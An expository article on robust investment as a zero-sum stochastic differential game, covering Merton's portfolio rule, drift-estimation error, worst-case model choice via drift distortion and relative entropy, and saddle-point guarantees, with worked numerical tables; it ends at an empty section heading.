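# Robust investment as a zero-sum stochastic differential game: the investor, the worst-case model and the saddle point

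## The investment problem and what the investor cannot know

Robust investment is a branch of mathematical finance that studies investors who do not fully trust their probability model. The ordinary theory of portfolio choice assumes one model of how prices move and finds the strategy with the highest expected utility under it. The robust theory considers a collection of plausible models and looks for the strategy with the highest worst-case expected utility. Mathematicians treat this as a zero-sum game in which the investor chooses a portfolio to maximize expected utility and a fictitious opponent chooses the model to minimize it. It is a stochastic differential game because both players continuously influence a quantity that follows a differential equation with a random term.

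The game grew out of an investment problem with no opponent, which the economist Robert Merton solved exactly in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty* (1969). His solution depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure well.

### Prices, wealth and utility

Suppose an investor can put money in two places, a bank account that pays a fixed rate r and a stock. In the standard model the stock price S changes over a short time dt according to

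dS/S = (r + b) dt + s dZ.

The left side is the percentage change in the price. On the right, the drift r + b is the average rate of return, and b is its excess over the bank rate r. The last term is noise, and the volatility s sets its size. Z is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate stretches of time are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the stretch.

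If b = 6% a year and s = 20%, the stock beats the bank by about 6 percentage points a year on average, and a typical year is about 20 points above or below that average. Over a single trading day, the drift contributes about 0.02% and the noise about 1.3%, more than fifty times as much. The ratio b/s, here 0.30, is the Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of reward per unit of risk.

Föllmer and Schied (2013), in *Probabilistic aspects of finance*, trace the Brownian motion model of prices to Louis Bachelier's doctoral thesis of 1900. Paul Samuelson later applied Brownian motion to percentage changes so that prices stay positive. The usual justification is that the market resembles a long run of coin tosses, since many people decide more or less independently whether to buy or sell, and the sum of many independent decisions looks like Brownian motion. Föllmer and Schied also cite an early warning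 from Henri Poincaré, who reported on Bachelier's thesis, that people in close touch with each other do not decide independently.

Now let w be the fraction of the investor's wealth X that she holds in the stock, with the rest in the bank. Her wealth follows

dX/X = (r + w·b) dt + w·s dZ.

Merton (1971), in *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model*, derived this equation by letting the time between trades shrink to zero in a market with no transaction costs. He allowed borrowing and short selling (selling borrowed shares), so w can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

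A utility function U measures how much the investor values each level of final wealth. The simplest choice is the logarithm, which gives equal value to equal percentage gains. Power utility, U(x) = x^(1 − gamma)/(1 − gamma), generalises it, where gamma is the relative risk aversion and log utility is the limiting case gamma = 1. A log investor would give up about 0.5% of her wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of it, and an investor with gamma = 3 would give up about 1.5%. These percentages are the same for rich and poor investors, a property economists call constant relative risk aversion.

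### Merton's rule

For log utility the best portfolio takes a few lines to find. Percentage changes do not add up over time: a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss turns $100 into $96. Itô's lemma, the chain rule for functions of Brownian motion, makes this exact. The logarithm of wealth grows at the rate

r + w·b − w²s²/2

plus a noise term that averages to zero. The investor therefore maximises w·b − w²s²/2 at each instant. This is a parabola in w that opens downwards, its slope is b − w·s², and the slope vanishes at

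w = b/s².

The same calculation applies at every moment and at every level of wealth, so the fraction never changes. At the optimum, the growth rate of log wealth exceeds the interest rate by b²/(2s²), half the squared Sharpe ratio.

With b = 6% and s = 20%, w is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, so an investor with $100 borrows $50 and holds $150 of stock. Her expected log growth above the bank rate is 1.5 × 6% − 1.5² × 2% = 4.5% a year. She has to trade to keep the fraction fixed. If the stock rises 10%, she holds $165 of stock against wealth of $115 and must buy another $7.50 to return to 1.5.

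For power utility the investor maximises w·b − gamma·w²s²/2, the certain growth rate above the bank rate that she would accept in exchange for her risky one. The rule becomes

w = b/(gamma·s²).

With gamma = 3 she holds half her wealth in the stock. Her log wealth then grows on average 2.5% a year faster than it would in the bank, but because she dislikes risk, the portfolio is worth only as much to her as an extra 1.5% a year on the bank rate. Merton also solved the problem for an investor who consumes along the way and found the same stock fraction, which does not depend on wealth or time.

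### Why drift is the weak point

The rule depends on two market parameters, b and s. In practice the investor estimates both from past prices, one far more accurately than the other.

The investor estimates the drift as the average yearly change in the logarithm of the price. When she adds up the daily changes, the intermediate prices cancel, leaving the last log price minus the first. Daily data therefore give her the same estimate as annual data, and its standard error after n years is s/√n however often she samples. In *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, Merton (1980) proved that the accuracy of the drift estimate depends only on the length of the record, whereas the accuracy of the variance estimate depends on the number of observations. He called estimates of expected return taken directly from the sample "almost useless".

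After 25 years the standard error of b is 20%/5 = 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is 6% plus or minus about 8%, which runs from −2% to 14%. The log investor's rule turns those ends into w = −0.5 and w = 3.5. At one end she sells the stock short, and at the other she borrows two and a half times her own wealth to buy it. A longer record helps slowly:

| Years of data | 95% band around b | 95% band around w (log utility) |
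|---|---|---|
| 10 | ± 12.4 points | ± 3.1 |
| 25 | ± 7.8 points | ± 2.0 |
| 100 | ± 3.9 points | ± 1.0 |
| 1,600 | ± 1.0 point | ± 0.25 |

The last row matches a calculation in *Robust maximization of asymptotic growth* (2010), which finds that estimating the drift to within one percentage point, with 95% probability, takes about 1,600 years. Even the sign of b takes a long time to determine. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, puts the necessary horizon on the order of one over the squared Sharpe ratio, which is often decades. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.30, an estimate of 6% takes 11 years to stand one standard error above zero and about 43 years to pass the usual 95% test.

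Volatility can be estimated more precisely than drift. Twenty-five years of daily prices give roughly 6,300 observations, enough to put s at 20% plus or minus about a third of a point if it stays constant. Merton noted that, in theory, observing prices continuously over any finite interval would reveal the variance exactly. In practice, very frequent data contain timing errors. If a stock's last trade of the day came an hour before the close, a price change recorded as covering six hours covers only five, and the variance estimate is off by a sixth. Volatility also changes over time. In Merton's US data, annual volatility averaged 27.9% from 1926 to 1946 and 13.8% from 1946 to 1978. Even so, much current work keeps the volatility fixed and treats the drift as uncertain. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues,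 2025) does this after screening for assets whose volatility is stable.

An investor who holds the fraction w when the right one is w* loses s²(w − w*)²/2 of growth a year. When the error in w comes from the standard error of the drift, s cancels, and a log investor who estimates b from n years of prices and treats the estimate as true loses 1/(2n) a year on average. With 25 years of data she loses 2 of the 4.5 percentage points a year that she could gain by holding the stock. With 11 years the expected loss is about as large as the whole gain, and she would have done as well on average to leave her money in the bank. *The relaxed investor and parameter uncertainty* (Rogers, 2001) compares the loss from unknown parameters with the loss from reviewing the portfolio only now and then, and finds that the first is typically larger.

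Some methods get more information from the historical record. Avdis and Wachter (2016), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the equity premium*, used dividends and prices as well as returns, and their estimate of the average excess return on US stocks since the war fell from 6.4% to 5.1%. At a volatility of 20%, that revision lowers the log investor's fraction from 1.6 to about 1.3. Goldenberg and Schmidt (1996), in *On Estimating the Expected Rate of Return in Diffusion Price Models*, confirmed Merton's result for the standard model but found that the drift is easier to estimate in some other models of price movement. To benefit from this, the investor must first know that one of those other models is right.

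### Risk and model uncertainty

If b is 6% and s is 20%, the investor still does not know what the stock will do, but she can calculate that it will trail the bank over the coming year with probability 42%. Economists call this risk, because the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are given. If b might instead be 3% or 9%, the probability is 48% or 36%, and she does not know which figure applies. This is model uncertainty, or ambiguity. In *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments*, Cont (2006) credits the distinction to the economist Frank Knight, and the evidence that it matters to people's choices to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work.

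In one of Ellsberg's thought experiments, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability for red in the second urn can explain both preferences, because a person who thinks red is less likely than black there should prefer that urn when black wins.

An investor with several candidate models can average over them by giving each drift a prior probability, updating the probabilities as prices come in, and maximising expected utility over the mixture. Bäuerle and Mahayni study Merton's problem in this form in *Optimal investment in ambiguous financial markets with learning*. Or she can judge each portfolio by its result under the worst model. The two approaches lead to different portfolios. Suppose b is either 3% or 9%, with even odds, and the investor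 has log utility. Expected growth is linear in b, so the investor who averages considers only the mean drift. She starts at w = 1.5, as if she were sure of 6%. Her expected growth is 9% a year if the drift is high and zero if it is low. The investor who guards against the worst model chooses w = 0.75, which is best when b is 3%. Her expected growth is 5.6% if the drift is high and 1.1% if it is low. Compared with the investor who averages, her expected growth is 1.1 points lower on average and 1.1 points higher in the worse case.

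The averaging investor learns about the drift from prices, but slowly, because the signal is weak. If the true drift is 9%, ten years of prices typically move her odds on that value from even to about three to two.

Cont gives reasons to doubt averaging. It requires a probability for every model, and nobody has much experience assigning such probabilities. Its main merit is better prediction, whereas a risk manager wants to know how large the danger is. He adds that banks already use probabilities for ordinary market risk and worst-case stress tests for the risk that the model is wrong. But he also notes that the worst-case approach corresponds to an infinite aversion to model uncertainty. The guarding investor above would hold 0.75 even if she thought the 3% drift had one chance in fifty, as long as she kept it on her list. Axioms for choice under ambiguity support the worst-case rule, but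 they do not determine which models belong on the list.

The worst-case criterion fits on one line:

choose the strategy that attains max over strategies of [ min over models P of E_P U(X_T) ],

where X_T is wealth at the end of the investment period T and E_P is the average under model P. Tevzadze and Toronjadze (2009), in *Robust utility maximization for diffusion market model with misspecified coefficients*, write it for a stock whose drift and volatility are each known only to lie in an interval.

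The criterion protects the investor only against the models over which the minimum is taken. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish doubt about how to weigh a family of models from doubt about the models themselves, which they call concern about misspecification. An investor who takes the minimum over several constant drifts has addressed the first doubt, but if the drift changes from year to year, none of her models is correct.

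Making the list longer also has a drawback. If the minimum is taken over every conceivable drift, some drift makes the result of any nonzero holding arbitrarily bad, so the investor's best choice under the criterion is to keep everything in the bank. A useful version has to start from a reference model, the one she has estimated (here b = 6% and s = 20%), and restrict how far the opponent may move from it, by a bound or a penalty.

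## The model chooser as the second player

In the game behind the worst-case criterion, the investor picks a strategy to raise her expected utility, and a fictitious opponent, the model chooser, picks a model to lower it.

The investor's control is w, the fraction of her wealth in the stock. The model chooser's control is phi, the drift distortion, which moves the stock's excess return from b to b + s·phi. Both players can change their controls at every instant, and one equation carries the effect of both:

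dX/X = (r + w·(b + s·phi)) dt + w·s dZ^phi,

where Z^phi is a Brownian motion under the model that phi produces. There is also only one payoff, E_phi U(X_T), the expected utility of final wealth under that model. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the game is zero-sum.

For log utility the payoff comes down to the growth rate of log wealth, which exceeds the bank rate on average by

w·b + w·s·phi − w²s²/2.

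Only the middle term involves both players. In the running example, with b = 6% and s = 20%, the growth rate above the bank rate in percent a year is:

| Stock fraction w | phi = +0.15 (b becomes 9%) | phi = 0 (6%) | phi = −0.15 (3%) | phi = −0.30 (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −5.0 | −3.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| 1.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0 | −4.5 |

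The investor picks a row and the model chooser picks a column. The model chooser chooses the lowest available drift if the investor's holding is positive and the highest if it is short. If phi is limited to between −0.15 and +0.15, the row with the best worst case is w = 0.75, as it was when b could only be 3% or 9%. If phi can also reach −0.30, every row except w = 0 has a negative entry, so the investor does best to stay in the bank. The middle term is linear in phi, so the worst case has no lower bound unless phi is limited.

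### From a new model to a new drift

A probability model assigns probabilities to the possible price paths. By Girsanov's theorem, choosing a model is nearly the same as choosing a number phi at each moment.

Take one short step of length dt. Under the reference model the noise dZ is normal with mean 0 and variance dt. Suppose the model chooser moves the mean to phi·dt and leaves the variance alone. Dividing the new normal density by the old one gives the likelihood ratio for that step,

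exp(phi·dZ − phi²·dt/2).

The likelihood ratio of a whole path is the product of these factors:

G_T = exp( ∫ phi dZ − ½ ∫ phi² dt ).

Under the new model, the probability of each path is its reference probability times G_T. If phi is held at −0.15 for one year, G_T is about 1.15 for a year in which the noise takes 20 points off the stock's return (Z = −1) and about 0.85 for a year in which it adds 20 points, so the bad year becomes about 15% more likely and the good year about 15% less likely.

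By Girsanov's theorem, Z^phi = Z − ∫ phi dt is a Brownian motion under the new model, even when phi is random and depends on everything that has happened so far. Substituting dZ = phi dt + dZ^phi into the price equation changes the drift from b to b + s·phi and leaves the volatility at s. A strategy earns the same wealth on a given price path under both models, but the path's probability changes. The payoff is therefore a weighted average under the reference model, E[G_T·U(X_T)], with weights G_T.

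G_T must average exactly one for the new probabilities to add up to one, and any bounded phi ensures this. Conversely, if Brownian noise is the only source of randomness, every model equivalent to the reference model (meaning that the same events are impossible under both) comes from some phi. Chen and Epstein (2002) use this converse in *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time* to describe whole sets of models. They give the distortion the opposite sign, which does not change the result.

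This method cannot handle doubt about volatility, which requires a different and harder game. A continuously observed path reveals its own volatility, so models with different volatilities allow different paths, and no phi can turn one into another.

When prices can jump, the model chooser can distort the jumps as well as the drift. Øksendal and Sulem (2011), in *Forward-backward SDE games and stochastic control under model uncertainty*, let it change the frequency of jumps of each size, provided that no frequency falls to zero. An investor who fears crashes can thus face a model in which crashes come more often. Azze, D'Auria and Ferrari (2026), in *Robust Ergodic Control of Jump-Diffusion Systems under Drift and Intensity Uncertainty*, study such a game for a manager who pays to push an inventory or a cash balance up or down. Here the manager minimises long-run cost and the model chooser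 maximises it. At every moment, the worst-case drift and jump frequency are each at one end of their permitted ranges. In their numerical examples, a manager who ignores model uncertainty loses most when the reference drift is positive, and those losses are especially sensitive to uncertainty about the jump frequency.

### Relative entropy

To restrain the model chooser, the investor needs a measure of how far a model lies from her reference model. The usual one is relative entropy, the expected log-likelihood ratio under the new model, E_phi[log G_T]. Replacing dZ by phi dt + dZ^phi in the formula for G_T gives

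log G_T = ∫ phi dZ^phi + ½ ∫ phi² dt.

The first integral averages to zero under the new model, which leaves

relative entropy = E_phi[ ∫ phi²/2 dt ].

Every unit of time adds phi²/2, so halving the distortion cuts the entropy to a quarter.

Relative entropy also shows how hard it is to tell two models apart. If the true excess drift is 3% and the reference model has 6%, phi is −0.15, and 25 years of prices give a relative entropy of 25 × 0.0225/2 = 0.28. An observer who uses those prices to pick the likelier model will be wrong about 35% of the time. After 100 years the entropy is 1.1 and the error rate is still 23%. An investor therefore has good reason to keep considering models with a small relative entropy, because her data could not have ruled them out.

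Changing the frequency of jumps adds a separate term to the entropy, and Azze and colleagues give its formula. If a crash comes once in ten years under the reference model, doubling its frequency adds 0.039 a year. A drift distortion with the same entropy would cut the excess return from 6% to about 0.4%, so a model with twice as many crashes is about as easy to detect as one in which stocks earn hardly more than the bank account.

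### Bounds, balls and penalties

The simplest limit is |phi| ≤ a at every instant. Chen and Epstein write the bound as kappa and call this case kappa-ignorance. The excess drift can then take any value between b − a·s and b + a·s, and can vary over time within that range. With several sources of noise, each can have its own bound, so an investor can trust her model of one source more than her model of another.

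The bound a is in the same units as the Sharpe ratio, so it is easy to compare with data. After n years, one standard error of b is s/√n, which corresponds to a = 1/√n. With 25 years of prices, a is 0.20 for one standard error and 0.39 for the 95% band, which reaches below zero.

For log utility, the model chooser's best reply to a positive w is phi = −a, which takes a·s·w off the growth rate. Chen and Epstein find the same pattern when they value an uncertain stream of consumption, where the deduction for ambiguity is proportional to volatility and the deduction for risk grows with its square. Ambiguity therefore matters more than risk for small positions. With a = 0.15, an investor who puts a tenth of her wealth in the stock loses 0.3 points of growth a year to ambiguity and only 0.02 to risk. Chen and Epstein suggest that part of the historical return on stocks is a reward for ambiguity,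 and that investors may hold few foreign shares because foreign markets are more ambiguous to them. The constant bound never tightens as data come in, which is a weakness. Chen and Epstein describe it as a model of someone who has already learned all that she can.

A relative-entropy ball limits the total distortion over the investment period. The model chooser may pick any model with relative entropy of at most eta, and can distribute the distortion unevenly over time. With eta = 0.28, it could hold phi at −0.15 for 25 years. It could also set phi = −0.75 for a single year, which turns an excess return of 6% into −9% for that year, and phi = 0 for the other 24 years. A bound of 0.15 on |phi| allows only the first of these models. The ball contains every model that satisfies the bound, so it is the larger set.

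The even spread does more harm to an investor with log utility and a constant holding. With w = 1.5, it lowers her expected log wealth by 1.1 in total, whereas the one bad year lowers it by 0.2. Concentrating the budget does more harm than spreading it evenly only when her exposure is much larger in some periods than in others.

The last approach replaces the fixed set with a price. The payoff becomes

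E_phi U(X_T) + theta × relative entropy,

with theta > 0. The term carries a plus sign because the model chooser minimises, so entropy raises the number that it wants to keep low. A very large theta pins the model chooser to the reference model, and a theta near zero sets it free. Øksendal and Sulem allow any convex penalty on the distortion, with relative entropy as a special case.

### How a ball becomes a penalty

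A Lagrange multiplier connects the ball with the penalty. Fix the investor's strategy and let the model chooser minimise expected utility subject to relative entropy of at most eta. The standard method puts a price theta on the constraint and minimises

E_phi U(X_T) + theta × (relative entropy − eta)

with no constraint. Expected utility is linear in the model and relative entropy is convex, so apart from degenerate cases some price leads to exactly the same worst model. The term theta × eta is a constant and has no effect on the choice, which leaves the penalty game. The price is also informative in itself, because it is the rate at which the worst expected utility falls as the ball grows.

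In the running example, with w = 1.5 and a horizon of 25 years, the model chooser picks phi = −0.15 when restricted to a ball of radius 0.28. If it faces a penalty instead, it minimises w·s·phi + theta·phi²/2 at each instant, which gives phi = −w·s/theta. Since w·s = 0.30, the two choices agree when theta = 0.30/0.15 = 2. This theta is the Lagrange multiplier on the radius constraint, so raising the radius by 0.01 would lower the worst expected log wealth by about 0.02.

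This match holds only for one strategy. If the investor cuts her holding to 0.75, the model chooser constrained to the ball still plays −0.15, and the matching theta falls to 1. If theta stayed at 2, the penalised model chooser would reply to the smaller holding with only −0.075. A penalised model chooser therefore distorts the model less against cautious portfolios than one with a fixed budget. An investor can set theta so that both games recommend the same portfolio, but she should not expect them to agree on how much worse the other portfolios are. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) studies several zero-sum games of this kind and relates them to one another and to max-min expected utility, the worst-case rule for which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989.

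### Wasserstein balls

Relative entropy works badly when the uncertainty is about a distribution over drifts. If one distribution puts all its probability on a drift of 6% and another puts it all on 5.9%, they have no outcome in common, and the relative entropy between them is infinite. The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.1 percentage points, because it measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

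Recent work brings this distance into continuous time. Blanchet and colleagues give the investor a prior distribution for the drift, which she updates from prices, and let the model chooser alter that prior once, within a Wasserstein ball. Liang, Liu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Portfolio Optimization with Discrepancy-based Posterior Ambiguity*, put the ball around the investor's current estimate of the drift and let its radius shrink as she grows more confident. This addresses the objection that the bound never tightens. But because the estimate and the radius both change, the model that looks worst at one date may no longer be the worst later, and the usual method of solving backwards from the final date fails. Liang and colleagues restore it by stating the limit in terms of the prices the investor has observed. In one version of their model, the drift may differ from the current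 estimate by at most a given amount on every path. Dividing that amount by s again gives a bound on phi, now centred on a moving estimate.

*Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (Gim, Yang and Kim, 2026) lets the opponent choose a new distribution of disturbances at each time step, then shrinks the step to zero. When the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly, only its mean matters, and the Wasserstein ball reduces to a limit on how far the mean can move. The opponent then has the same kind of power as under kappa-ignorance. The parallel covers only the drift, because the limit averages out the random noise and so has no counterpart to the investor's risk term.

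They also test how well a sample can set the radius. In simulations, they choose it by resampling the data, aiming for a ball that contains the true distribution 90% of the time. The ball did so 89% of the time with 1,000 observations and 82% of the time with ten. An investor with a short record who sets her limit this way would get less protection than she intended.

### From pursuit games to portfolios

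Rufus Isaacs founded the theory of differential games by studying pursuit problems, such as a missile chasing an aircraft, and published a textbook on it in 1965. In one of his best-known examples, the driver of a fast car with a wide turning circle tries to run down a slower but more agile pedestrian. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman-Isaacs (HJBI) equation, the partial differential equation for the value of such a game, is partly named after him.

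Talay and Zheng (2002), in *Worst case model risk management*, study a game between a trader, who wants a strategy that performs well whatever the true model of prices is, and a market that systematically acts against her. Their trader minimises risk and their market maximises it, whereas here the investor maximises the payoff and the model chooser minimises it. Changing the sign of the payoff turns one game into the other. Talay and Zheng proved that the value of their game is the only solution of its HJBI equation, in a generalised sense that does not require the value to be smooth. They also interpreted the starting value of the best portfolio as the least money needed to face the worst possible damage.

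In 2008, Sure Mataramvura and Bernt Øksendal studied a game for an investor who wants to minimise a convex risk measure. Øksendal and Sulem (2014), in *Risk minimization in financial markets modeled by Itô-Lévy processes*, explain such a measure as the amount of cash that would make a position acceptable, where a mix of two positions never has more risk than the average of their risks. Any such measure can also be written as the largest value, over models, of the expected loss minus a penalty for each model. An investor who minimises it is therefore playing against a penalised model chooser, even if the investor never considered model uncertainty.

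In *Portfolio optimization under model uncertainty and BSDE games* (2011), Øksendal and Sulem returned to the investor who maximises utility while "the market" picks the model. The HJBI equation works when the current state contains everything relevant to the future. For prices whose behaviour depends on their whole history, they instead used backward stochastic differential equations, which run from a known final value back to the present. Their other 2011 paper adds consumption and lets the two players act on different information, and in it they look for a strategy and a model at which max-min and min-max are equal.

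## Why a saddle point gives a robust strategy

A saddle point consists of a strategy and a model that are best replies to each other. The strategy guarantees the investor a known level of expected utility as long as the true model lies in her model set, and no other strategy guarantees more. Both claims have short proofs that use no assumptions about markets.

### Lower value, upper value and saddle point

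Write J(w, P) for the investor's expected utility when she follows strategy w and model P is true. If she commits to w, she can count on the minimum of J(w, P) over the models in the set. The lower value is the best guarantee of this kind:

lower value = max over w of [ min over P of J(w, P) ].

If the model chooser commits to P instead, the investor can earn at most the maximum of J(w, P) over her strategies. The upper value is the lowest such cap:

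upper value = min over P of [ max over w of J(w, P) ].

The lower value never exceeds the upper value. For any w and any P, the guarantee that comes with w is at most J(w, P), which is at most the cap that comes with P. Every guarantee therefore lies at or below every cap.

A saddle point consists of a strategy w* and a model P* in the set that satisfy

J(w, P*) ≤ J(w*, P*) ≤ J(w*, P) for every strategy w and every model P in the set.

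The left inequality means that w* is the best strategy if P* is the true model, and the right inequality means that P* is the model under which w* does worst.

Øksendal and Sulem show that a saddle point (w*, P*) makes the lower and upper values equal. No strategy does better than w* under P*, so the most the investor can get under P* is J(w*, P*), and the upper value is at most that number. No model gives w* a lower payoff than P* does, so w* guarantees the investor J(w*, P*), and the lower value is at least that number. The lower value cannot exceed the upper value, so both equal J(w*, P*), which is the value v of the game.

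A game can have several saddle points, but all of them have the same value, and the strategy from one also forms a saddle point with the model from another. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) uses this property to prove that the worst case in its game is unique. The proof assumes that there are two, pairs the strategy from one saddle point with the model from the other, and derives a contradiction. Other games can have many worst cases. *Robust Utility Maximization with Lévy Processes* (2015) describes an investor who may neither borrow nor sell short, in a market where every model in the set has a drift of zero or less and no jumps. She holds no risky assets, so every model in the set is a worst case.

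Several strategies can also tie for the best guarantee. If one strategy pays 2 under both of two models, and another pays 2 under one and 3 under the other, both guarantee 2, but the second is better because it never pays less and can pay more. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) studies how to break such ties when someone designs rules for others. It adapts refinements from game theory that favour strategies that still do well when the opponent makes mistakes. These refinements suit a fictitious opponent because there is no reason to expect it to play perfectly.

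### The argument for robustness

The argument that w* protects the investor has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The true model lies in the model set.
2. P* is the worst reply to w*, so J(w*, P) ≥ v for every P in the set.
3. Therefore w* earns an expected utility of at least v under the true model.

The investor can check the second premise by calculation, but the first is a claim about the world. *Robust utility maximization without model compactness* (Backhoff Veraguas and Fontbona, 2014) points out that statistical methods can give only a confidence region for the true model, so the investor can make the first premise likely but never certain. She does not have to believe that P* is the true model or that anyone is acting against her.

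The conclusion uses only the right half of the saddle-point condition. A strategy that solves the max-min problem earns at least the lower value under every model in the set, whether or not the game has a saddle point. The left half adds a proof that w* is the best choice. In *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice* (2007), Föllmer, Schied and Weber write it as a single chain, which holds for any competing strategy w:

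min over P of J(w, P) ≤ J(w, P*) ≤ J(w*, P*) = min over P of J(w*, P).

The worst case of any strategy w is no better than its result under the worst-case model P*. That result is no better than the result of w* under P*, which is the worst case of w*. So w* has the best worst case, and the investor only has to compare strategies under P* to show this, rather than find the worst case of every rival. The same argument covers strategies that use a coin toss, which matters in the example below.

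The saddle point also removes any advantage from moving second. If the investor could learn the model before choosing her strategy, her worst result would be the upper value, which is again v. Because w* is the best strategy under P*, she can compute it by ordinary expected utility maximisation once she knows P*.

### A game without a saddle point

Suppose the investor has two strategies and her set contains two models, with these expected utilities:

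| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best result under the model | 4 | 3 | |

B has the better worst case, so the lower value is 2. The upper value is 3, the smaller of the two caps. No cell is a saddle point. If the investor plays B, the model chooser prefers model 1. Under model 1 the investor prefers A, but if she plays A, the model chooser prefers model 2, and under model 2 she prefers B again.

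B still guarantees 2, but an investor who learned the model before choosing would get at least 3, so the order of moves matters. B is the best strategy under model 2, where it earns 3 and A earns 1. B's worst case is model 1, where it earns 2 and A earns 4. So no model in the table is both B's worst case and one under which B is the best strategy.

The investor can get a better guarantee than B's by randomising. If she plays A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, she expects 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 2 = 2.5 under model 1 and 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3 = 2.5 under model 2. The model chooser can prevent her from expecting more by choosing each model with probability 1/2, since A and B then both pay 2.5 on average. The two mixtures form a saddle point with value 2.5.

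Randomising can remove model uncertainty. Föllmer and colleagues consider an agent who can bet 1,000 on either of two scenarios without knowing their probabilities. If she chooses her bet by tossing a fair coin, she wins with probability one half whichever scenario occurs. This also works with Ellsberg's urn, whose mix of colours is unknown, provided that nobody can change the mix after seeing how the coin lands.

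The example also shows that a best reply to the worst-case model can be a poor choice. When a fair coin picks the model, A, B and every mixture of them earn 2.5, but A guarantees only 1 and B only 2. *Random Cap* (2026) finds the same pattern in a delegation problem, where a principal lets a better-informed agent act up to a cap. Under the worst-case distribution, the principal does equally well with any fixed cap in a range, but every fixed cap guarantees strictly less than the best lottery over caps.

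The investor with log utility doesn't need to randomize, because she can divide her money. Suppose she tossed a coin to decide whether to put 50% or 150% of her wealth in the stock. Holding 100% instead would give her the same average exposure with less variance, and would raise her growth by half a percentage point a year.

### The log investor with a bounded drift

Take the running example, with b = 6% and s = 20%, and let the model chooser pick any drift distortion phi between −0.1 and 0.1. The excess return can then lie anywhere between 4% and 8%. The growth rate of log wealth above the bank rate, in percent a year, is

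J(w, phi) = 6w + 20·w·phi − 2w².

The saddle point is w = 1 and phi = −0.1. To check the left inequality, fix phi at −0.1. The growth rate becomes

4w − 2w² = 2 − 2(w − 1)²,

which is at most 2 and reaches 2 only at w = 1. For the right inequality, fix w at 1. The growth rate becomes 4 + 20·phi, which is at least 2 because phi is at least −0.1. The value of the game is 2% a year.

| Stock fraction w | phi = −0.1 (b becomes 4%) | phi = 0 (6%) | phi = +0.1 (8%) |
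|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The saddle point is the entry 2.0 in the first column, which is the largest number in its column and the smallest in its row. Merton's rule at the reference model gives w = 1.5, with growth of 4.5% if the reference model is right and 1.5% in the worst case. The robust investor gets 4% and 2% in the same two cases, so she gives up half a percentage point in the first to gain half a point in the second. The two portfolios do equally well when the true excess return is 5%.

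The inequalities also hold when the players change their choices over time. If the investor keeps w at 1, her growth rate is at least 2% at every instant, however phi moves within its bounds. If phi stays at −0.1, no trading rule, even one that uses the whole price history, can bring her growth rate above 2% at any instant. The guarantee therefore holds even if the drift varies over time between 4% and 8%.

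The strategy w = 1 is also the only robust strategy. The investor's strategy from one saddle point and the model from another also form a saddle point, so any robust strategy must be a best reply to phi = −0.1, and w = 1 is the only best reply.

The robust investor trades exactly as if she believed the excess return was 4%, although 4% is not her forecast. If she considered selling the stock short, the worst case would be 8%, and she would judge the short position by that figure. The model P* is the worst case for one particular strategy, and she uses it only to judge that strategy.

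With several stocks the calculation is longer but follows the same steps. In *Robust Utility Maximizing Strategies under Model Uncertainty and their Convergence* (2019), Sass and Westphal study an investor who must keep a fixed total fraction of her wealth in stocks. They find the best strategy for a candidate drift, show that this drift is also the worst one for that strategy, and use the resulting saddle point to prove that max-min equals min-max. *Robust Utility Maximization in a Multivariate Financial Market with Stochastic Drift* (2020) restates the result for drifts in an ellipsoid around an estimate, the usual shape of a confidence region for several estimated averages.

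### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns expected utility, so the robust investor can still lose money. Suppose the worst-case model is true and she holds w = 1 for 25 years. Her log wealth relative to the bank account then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so she ends up behind the bank account with probability 31%. With w = 1.5 that probability is 40%. Even if the reference model is right, the robust strategy ends up behind the bank account with probability 16%.

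Outside the model set she has no guarantee. If the true excess return is 1%, holding w = 1 reduces her growth rate by one percentage point a year. If the excess return is 4% but the volatility is 25% instead of 20%, her growth rate falls from 2% to 0.9%. The guarantee doesn't cover this second case because the set contains only models with the estimated volatility.

In the running example, the first premise is also weak. With 25 years of data, the band from 4% to 8% extends only half a standard error to each side of the estimate. A band of that width contains the true drift about 38% of the time, so the guarantee probably does not apply. The 95% band contains zero, so an investor who used it would hold no stock and would be guaranteed only the return on a bank deposit.

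A penalty softens the boundary. In the penalised game, the right-hand inequality becomes

E_P U(X_T) ≥ v − theta × (relative entropy of P)

for every model P, where X_T is the wealth that the robust strategy produces. The investor gets a floor under every model, and the floor sinks as the model moves away from the reference model. With theta = 2 the running example has the same saddle point as before, w = 1 and phi = −0.1, and the value of the game is 3% a year. If phi is constant, the guarantee is a growth rate of at least 3% − phi². At phi = −0.15, which lies outside the band from −0.1 to 0.1, the floor is 0.75% and the strategy earns 1%.

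### Least favourable measures

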